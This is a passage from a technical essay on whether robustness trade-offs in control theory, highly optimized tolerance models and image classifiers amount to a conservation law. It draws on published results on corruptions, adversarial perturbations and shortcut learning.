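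The total loss in this example is not fixed. If the budget doubles and the designer divides it in the same proportions, every $r_i$ doubles and every loss halves, so the expected loss falls to 0.6 under the original forecast and to 5.4 after a swap. Doyle and Carlson's own formula in the corresponding case is $l=c(1/r-1)$, where $c$ is a constant and each $r_i$ is at most 1. With this formula, the best allocation is the same, but a budget of 2 would eliminate both losses.

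For a fixed budget, the model can look like a conservation law. Since $r_i=1/l_i$ in the illustration, any design that spends the whole budget satisfies

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{l_i}=R,$$

so reducing one loss means increasing another. But the constant is simply the budget, and anyone who can afford more resources can change it.

Data compression is an exception, because there the budget comes from a theorem. Doyle and Carlson built their model as a generalization of Claude Shannon's theory of coding, in which a computer replaces each symbol of a message with a string of bits called a code word. Common symbols get short code words and rare ones get long ones. To make the message readable without separators, no code word may be the beginning of another. This is possible only if the lengths $l_i$ satisfy Kraft's inequality,

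$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1.$$

Here the resource is $r_i=2^{-l_i}$, and spending more money cannot raise the budget above 1. For example, four code words with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits use the whole budget. If their symbols have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four code words of equal length. If the order of the frequencies reverses and the code stays the same, the average rises to about 2.6 bits. A HOT trade-off can therefore rest on a proved limit, but the proof has to come from the particular problem, not from the general theory.

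Doyle and Carlson compared their model with records of 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and 130,000 web file transfers, and the size distributions agreed closely. They acknowledge that nobody had optimized those forests or websites as a whole. Recent fires also follow much the same distribution as fires from before people intervened, which makes deliberate design a doubtful explanation. The comparison tests only the predicted power law, not whether these systems become fragile when the hazards change.

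### A risk-averse designer

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argue in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that maximizing a forest's average yield is dangerous even when the firebreaks are perfect and the forecast is right, because fire sizes then follow a power law and disastrous fires are too frequent. A forester might reasonably give up some average yield to avoid losing most of the forest.

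In a continuous version of the forest model, the best area for a patch is proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, where $p$ is the local density of sparks. Patches are therefore 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. For a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, the share of fires larger than a given size falls as a power law with an exponent of 3/2, compared with about 1/2 for real forest fires.

The allocation model does give 1/2. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle attribute the difference to the density of firebreaks. The continuous model assumes that firebreaks are dense enough for patch size to vary smoothly across the forest. This assumption fails where firebreaks are few and patches are large.

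Newman and colleagues then replaced average yield with a measure borrowed from the economics of risk. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the designer's utility is

$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ now measures attitude to risk. With $\alpha=1$, maximizing average utility is the same as minimizing the average area burnt, for a given total of firebreaks. With a negative $\alpha$, utility falls without limit as $s$ approaches 1, so the designer will accept many small losses to avoid a total one. They call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

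On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the ordinary HOT design had a mean yield of 0.904. The yield fell only to 0.900 with $\alpha=-3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha=-5$, while very large fires became much rarer and total losses disappeared. The change looks somewhat larger when measured by losses, since the share of the grid lost to fires and firebreaks rose by about a sixth, from 9.6% to 11.2%, in the most cautious design ($\alpha=-5$).

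These figures apply to the pattern of sparks that the designer expected. Newman and colleagues only conjecture that a COLD forest would also lose less to fire if that pattern changed or a gap in a firebreak merged two patches, because its largest patches are smaller. They note that Carlson and Doyle made a similar conjecture in 1999.

The two-hazard illustration supports the conjecture. Suppose a cautious designer minimizes the average squared loss, which gives large losses extra weight. The best allocation is then 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. Expected loss under the original forecast rises by 5%, from 1.20 to 1.26, but expected loss after a swap falls by almost half, from 10.9 to 5.6. This is still much worse than the expected loss of 2 under an even split, so caution about large losses only partly substitutes for doubting the forecast. Newman and colleagues warn that risk aversion could raise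 expected loss more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's allocation model.

Carlson and Doyle seem to accept the main point. Their 2005 paper with Manning cites Newman and colleagues' result that a cost function that heavily weights large events can cut off the power law. They had also written in 2000 that a designer can protect against design flaws or multiple sparks by giving up some yield, and that engineers commonly back off from the peak for this reason. So the disagreement is mostly about what designers try to maximize. The original theory applies if designers care only about average performance, but much of the extreme fragility goes away if they fear large losses.

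### HOT and the Bode integral

Csete and Doyle connect the two ideas. They describe the combination of steady performance and rare catastrophic failure as intrinsic to "highly optimized feedback regulation", and they offer Bode's integral as the rigorous form of the trade-off. But the forest and allocation models neither contain nor imply the integral. These models have no feedback loop or frequencies, and their limits come from the space on a grid or the size of a budget.

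Bode's theorem also differs from the HOT models in that it doesn't depend on optimization. It holds for any loop that meets its conditions, however well or badly the controller is tuned. In the HOT models, a system becomes sensitive to a change in the hazards only when a designer has tuned it to an uneven forecast.

"Fragility" also changes meaning. Where a feedback loop has positive fragility, it makes a disturbance larger than it would be without a controller. In the allocation model, spending never increases a loss. Hazard B causes a loss of 11 because it received few resources, and would cause a larger loss with none.

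Some of Csete and Doyle's other examples are closer to what happens in a loop, because the protective machinery itself does the damage. They imagine a toy robot whose control system avoids obstacles. A small software bug could make the robot seek collisions, which a simpler toy without the control system could not do. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue more generally that complexity arises in highly evolved systems mainly to create robustness, but can itself become a source of new fragility. They describe a common risk, but do not claim that the new fragility must equal the robustness gained.

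Carlson and Doyle state the theory most strongly in the abstract of *Complexity and robustness* (2002), where they call specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour "inevitably intertwined". Even there, they name no quantity with a fixed total. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review of several explanations for power laws, says more cautiously that optimization under uncertainty "might lead to" these features. The cautious wording fits the models better, since an even forecast, a larger budget or a more risk-averse designer can reduce the fragility.

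## Is anything conserved in an image classifier?

Bode's theorem does not apply to a standard image classifier, which has no feedback loop. Classifiers could still obey a different conservation law, but only if the total of some quantity stayed the same whatever the training method.

### Bode's conditions and an image classifier

| | Feedback loop | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the signal | The output returns and affects the next correction | The image passes through once |
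| Frequency | Cycles per unit of time | Cycles across the image |
| Available information | Past values only | Every pixel at once |
| Response | Linear in the basic theorem | Nonlinear, and the answer changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary |
| Fragility | $\ln\lvert S\rvert$ | No standard equivalent |

Without a feedback loop, the loop gain $L$ is zero and $S=1/(1+L)=1$ at every frequency. Bode's integral is then trivially zero and puts no limit on what the network does with an image. Training is a kind of feedback loop, since it measures the network's errors and corrects the parameters, but it ends before anyone tests the network on foggy images.

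Causality matters as much as feedback. Iglesias and Zang traced the law to the fact that a controller can use only past values, and a row of pixels shows how the total changes without that restriction. Suppose a filter estimates the disturbance at each pixel from neighbouring pixels and subtracts the estimate. If it copies the pixel to the left, it multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ (in radians per pixel) by $S_1=1-e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega}$. If it averages the pixels on both sides, it multiplies the wave by $S_2=1-\cos\omega$. Averaging the logarithms over all frequencies gives

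$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\ln|S_1|\,d\omega=0,\qquad \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\ln|S_2|\,d\omega=-\ln 2\approx-0.69.$$

Both filters double the amplitude of the fastest wave, but the one-sided filter suppresses waves over only a third of the frequency range, while the two-sided filter suppresses them over half. Only the one-sided filter obeys a conservation law. A classifier takes input from both sides of every pixel, so the argument from causality does not apply to it.

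Work on neural networks also uses the word "fragility", but with another meaning. *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2023) calls a network's parameters fragile if removing them makes its performance worse, robust if performance stays the same and antifragile if it improves. These definitions don't fix the number of parameters of each kind in a network.

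Any conservation law for classifiers would also have to hold accuracy fixed, because a classifier can be robust at every frequency if it doesn't have to be accurate. For example, a program that answers "cat" for every photograph has no sensitivity at any frequency.

The linear classifier with two frequency bands shows that holding accuracy roughly fixed is not enough to produce a Bode-type law. Its fixed class margin requires $2w_L+0.2w_H=1$, which fixes a weighted sum of the sensitivities rather than the sum of their logarithms. Noise training lowers $\ln w_L+\ln w_H$ from $-0.59$ to $-0.96$. Under the margin constraint this sum can never exceed $-0.47$, but it can fall without limit as either weight approaches zero, so total fragility is bounded above but not conserved. Ignoring the low band completely would make the sum minus infinity but reduce clean accuracy only from 95.8% to 92.1%.

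### Summed errors on CIFAR-10-C

The published accuracies allow a rough numerical test, which is not in the original paper. Yin and colleagues list the accuracy of each model on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. With $E_k(f)$ as the error of model $f$ on corruption $k$, and $f_0$ as the naturally trained model, let

$$T(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{15}\ln\frac{E_k(f)}{E_k(f_0)}.$$

Halving the error on one corruption adds $-0.69$ to the total and doubling it on another adds $+0.69$, so the two cancel. If something like fragility were conserved across these corruptions, $T$ would stay at zero. The results are:

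| Model | Sum of gains | Sum of losses | Total $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 6.8 | 2.7 | −4.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| AutoAugment | 7.8 | 0.1 | −7.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 5.9 | 1.8 | −4.1 |
| High-pass filter | 0.0 | 5.4 | +5.4 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Dividing $T$ by 15 gives the average change in log error. By that measure, Gaussian augmentation lowers the typical error by 24%, adversarial training by 7% and AutoAugment by 40%, while the high-pass filter raises it by 43%. The totals are not constant and differ even in sign.

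Some of these totals depend heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. Adding one more corruption like fog and one more like contrast would make the total for adversarial training slightly positive, and adding three more of each would do the same for Gaussian augmentation. AutoAugment is a much stronger counterexample, because its error rose on only one corruption, pixelation, and only slightly. It would take about 87 more corruptions like pixelation to bring its total up to zero. The total does not include the blind spots that Yin and colleagues found in the AutoAugment model, because they are at single frequencies that the benchmark does not test.

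A more basic problem is that a classifier's error doesn't measure its sensitivity to corruption. The program that always answers "cat" has an error of 90% on every corruption, so its total is about $+22.6$, even though no corruption can change its answer.

The models also differ in accuracy on clean images. If we try to correct for this by dividing each model's errors by its own clean error before taking logarithms, the totals become $-12.0$ for Gaussian augmentation, $-19.4$ for adversarial training and $-4.8$ for AutoAugment. These are still far from equal, and the correction favors models that do badly on clean images, which is why adversarial training comes out best.

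### Measuring sensitivity directly

A better test would measure how much each spatial frequency moves a network's outputs. A classifier computes a score for every category and chooses the highest. Let $z(X)$ be the list of scores for image $X$, and $U_{i,j}$ the single-frequency patterns used for Fourier heat maps. With a small wave strength $v$, the sensitivity at one frequency is

$$s_{i,j}(f)=\frac{1}{v}\,\mathbb{E}_X\big\lVert z(X+vU_{i,j})-z(X)\big\rVert.$$

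The quantity to compare between networks would be the sum of $\ln s_{i,j}$ over a complete set of waves, including the sine and cosine versions of each. The networks would need equal accuracy on clean images and a common scale for their scores, since doubling every score doubles the measured sensitivity without changing any answer.

Yin and colleagues have already measured part of this. Besides mapping error rates, they measured how much each wave changes the outputs of a network's intermediate layers. But their networks range from 87% to 97% in clean accuracy, and their standard waves for CIFAR-10 are strong enough to be plainly visible. A new experiment would need much weaker waves and networks matched in accuracy, perhaps by stopping the training of the better ones early.

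Even then, a constant total would be surprising. In a linear feedback loop that does not change over time, waves of different frequencies do not mix, which is a good reason to add up the response one frequency at a time. A classifier does mix frequencies, and the total would depend on which complete set of patterns the experimenter used.

Control theory has a version of the law that avoids this dependence by using the determinant of $S$, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove it for systems with as many outputs as inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores, so around any image, very small changes in at least 3,062 independent directions leave the scores unchanged, to a first approximation. A total that included these directions would be minus infinity for every network.

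### Two attacks whose accuracies add up to one

In one simple setting, there is a provable trade-off between perturbation types that no classifier can avoid. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider two equally common categories, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

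The constant $\alpha$ sets how informative the weak features are as a group. With $\alpha=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, each weak feature has a mean of $\pm0.02$ and a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless alone. But the sign of the weak features' sum gives the correct category 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2\eta$ may change every feature by up to that amount. This is enough to shift all the weak features from the mean of one category to the mean of the other, but it barely changes $x_0$. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ limit of 2, meaning that the sizes of its changes add up to at most 2, can reverse $x_0$ but cannot shift thousands of weak features that far.

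Now compare an example with $y=+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack and one with $y=-1$ after the $\ell_1$ attack. In both, $x_0$ points toward $+1$ and the weak features point toward $-1$. The two attacked examples have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. If it answers $+1$ on a share $q$ of them, it is right on a share $q$ of the first group and $1-q$ of the second. The same holds with the categories exchanged. Writing $A_\infty$ and $A_1$ for accuracy under these two attacks,

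$$A_\infty+A_1=1$$

for every classifier. The attackers might have even better options, so the average error under the worst permitted attacks is at least 1/2. A classifier that ignores its input does equally well.

This is a real conservation law, and it holds without feedback or linearity. The sum of two accuracies is conserved as long as the data and the size of each attack are fixed. With different attack sizes, Tramèr and Boneh construct a nonlinear classifier with an error of at most 35%, even if the attacker chooses the worse attack for each example. Their construction uses $\alpha=2$, at least 200 weak features, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $1.5\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ limit of 3. The classifier uses the sign of $x_0$ but not its magnitude, so a large change to that feature does no more damage than a change just big enough to reverse its sign.

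An attacker who combines the two kinds of change still defeats every classifier in that setting. The attacker can use two-thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget to remove the difference between the categories in all the weak features, and a third of the $\ell_1$ budget to set $x_0$ to zero. The example then contains no information about its category.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with small rotations and shifts, which they model as moving the strong feature to an unknown position. If the feature can move to 49 positions, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under the noise, and another can do so under the rotations and shifts. But any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two perturbation types.

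The trade-off is much milder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had an accuracy of 71.0% under those attacks, and one trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks had 66.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks, an average of 68.6%. A third network, trained on whichever attack was worse for each image, averaged 64.1% across the two types. This was 4.5 points lower, but it was higher than the average for either of the first two networks when tested on both types (44.9% and 60.0%), so total robustness to the two types was not fixed.

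Noise and fog would trade off as these attacks do only if a foggy picture of a cat looked like a noisy picture of a dog. Common corruptions usually leave the object recognisable, and AutoAugment's results on both kinds are further evidence that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for them. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images, and they leave the connection with common corruptions to further work.

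### Too little sensitivity

The program that always answers "cat" also does so when someone replaces the cat with a dog, and no corruption benchmark detects this failure. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An adversarial example is sensitivity-based if a small change alters the model's answer but not the true category, and invariance-based if a small change alters the true category but not the model's answer.

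The trade-off arises because distance in pixel values is a poor measure of a change in meaning. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by a norm of 19, while random noise of the same norm is invisible. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular image into one of another category. If training makes the model keep its label under all changes up to a size larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the model will also keep its label when the category changes. If training covers only changes up to $\varepsilon^*$ or less, a larger change that preserves the category may still alter the label.

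The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 40 people as judges. One researcher edited digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 of the brightness range. For 88% of these images, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. One published model was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change within this limit, but its answers matched the judges' on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it defines accuracy by the original label, even when people no longer see that digit.

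Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with the judges less often on images whose digit had changed. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

The researchers also argue that a network can be too robust and still score well on the usual test because datasets contain features that predict the category and remain after large changes to the image, but do not define the category. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A network that uses this clue loses little accuracy on standard test images, so they don't reveal the mistake.

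This trade-off holds for a fixed way of measuring the size of a change. A measure that matched human judgement would remove it, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task. The trade-off is therefore difficult to escape in practice, but this result does not set a minimum for the two failures combined, since a classifier that always agreed with people would have neither.

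Excessive invariance probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy in fog. Fog normally leaves the category unchanged, so a model that misclassifies a foggy picture is too sensitive to the fog. Kireev and colleagues also found that accuracy in fog fell after training on changes far too small to turn one object into another.

### Losing one shortcut's support

A different trade-off appears when researchers stop a network from using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the category in the training images but not in general. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on images with several shortcuts at once, such as a car's background and the objects that usually appear near it. Across many architectures and training methods, reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Watermarks are another shortcut, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1%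 on ImageNet to 49.4% on ImageNet-W, a version with a watermark added to the pictures.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the finding with a linear classifier, which is simpler than conservation, where a network would have a fixed amount of reliance to distribute. Each feature contributes evidence of a certain strength, which Alavi calls its salience. The real object contributes $s_c$, and shortcut $j$ contributes $s_j$, which is positive if the shortcut points to the correct category and negative if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is correct when the total $M$ is above zero. Training on images in which a shortcut varies at random removes that shortcut's contribution.

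For example, let the object have a salience of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. On an image with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is

$$M=2-3+2=1,$$

and the answer is correct. After training removes the watermark's influence, the total is $2-3=-1$ and the answer is wrong. It looks as though the classifier now relies more on the background, but the weight on the background has not changed. It has only lost the watermark's accidental support.

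The worst case also improves. On an image where both shortcuts mislead, the total rises from $-3$ to $-1$ when training removes the watermark's influence, and to $2$ when it also removes the background's. Alavi proves that, in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Training does not have to cover every shortcut, because the classifier is always correct once the object's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts.

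Alavi found the same pattern in a deep network trained on photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark were shortcuts. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Shortcuts covered in training | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
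| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Covering one shortcut lowered accuracy by four to six points on images where the other misled the network, while covering both raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 32 points. The losses can be much larger with more shortcuts. In an artificial task with eight kinds of shortcut, covering four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only uncovered shortcuts misled the network.

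These experiments used exact edits to the shortcuts. When Alavi instead edited the bird photographs with generative models, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9%, because many of the edits failed to change the background. Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy on ordinary test images, where the shortcut was useful. The size of this drop depends on how well the network can recognise the object, and better training data could reduce it.

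The linear model leaves out much of how deep networks combine cues. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a network trained with a strong and a weak shortcut may rely less on the strong one, and describes the interaction between shortcuts as largely unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to use unknown ones, which a test for the known ones would miss. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also report that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces reliance on several shortcuts without amplifying others.

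Loss of support may also explain part of the trade-off between noise and fog. In the two-band linear classifier, before any rescaling, noise training reduces the high-band weight from 10 to 1.1 and the low-band weight from 0.50 to 0.48. The classifier's response to low frequencies barely changes, but it loses most of the high-frequency evidence that previously outweighed errors at low frequencies. Its sensitivity to low frequencies therefore rises only relative to the total evidence, which has shrunk. If this is right, a network could avoid the trade-off by finding new evidence to replace what it lost in noise training, as may have happened when Rusak and colleagues combined noise with stylised images.

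### Training images as a forecast of hazards

In the allocation model from highly optimized tolerance (HOT), a designer divides a limited budget among hazards according to their probabilities. This model needs no feedback loop, so it looks like a closer match for classifiers than Bode's integral. Training minimises average loss over the training images, so the mixture of images acts as a forecast of the inputs the network will receive, while the amount of data and the size of the network act as the budget.

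Some results fit this parallel well. Under natural training, noise has a probability of almost zero, and the trained networks handle it badly. AutoAugment corresponds to a broader forecast, and it improves results on nearly every corruption. Adversarial training resembles Newman and colleagues' cautious designer because it minimizes the worst loss within a limit. Pretraining on many more photographs corresponds to a bigger budget, and it reduced errors on noise, contrast and fog together.

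The details of the allocation model fit image classifiers less well. In the model, resources allocated to one hazard give no protection against another. In a network, the same features can help with many corruptions, so Gaussian augmentation also improves accuracy on glass blur and pixelation. The result of training on noise with the spectrum of fog is an even worse fit. Under the model, this training should improve accuracy in fog because it allocates more resources to a very similar hazard, but accuracy fell.

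The model also mispredicts the effect of rare hazards, at least with a loss of $1/r$. When one of two hazards falls from half of all cases to 1%, its loss under the best allocation rises from 2 to 11. But Mintun and colleagues' networks kept a low error on impulse noise even when it was very rare in training. A network evidently does not divide its resources among corruptions in proportion to the square root of their frequency.

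It is also unclear which resource is limited. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images while learning to resist two attacks at once, yet did worse on new images than networks trained against only one of the attacks. Because the networks could fit the training data, their size is a less likely cause than a shortage of data or of features that withstand both attacks.

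The HOT parallel is therefore an analogy, as is the comparison with Bode's integral. To turn it into a theory, someone would have to identify a resource that a network divides among corruptions and measure how much each one receives. They could start by training networks of several sizes on different amounts of data, with varying proportions of noise and fog. If a shared resource causes the trade-off, adding noise should reduce performance on fog by steadily less as the data or the network grows. If the reduction stays the same, the cause is more likely to be which features the training favours.
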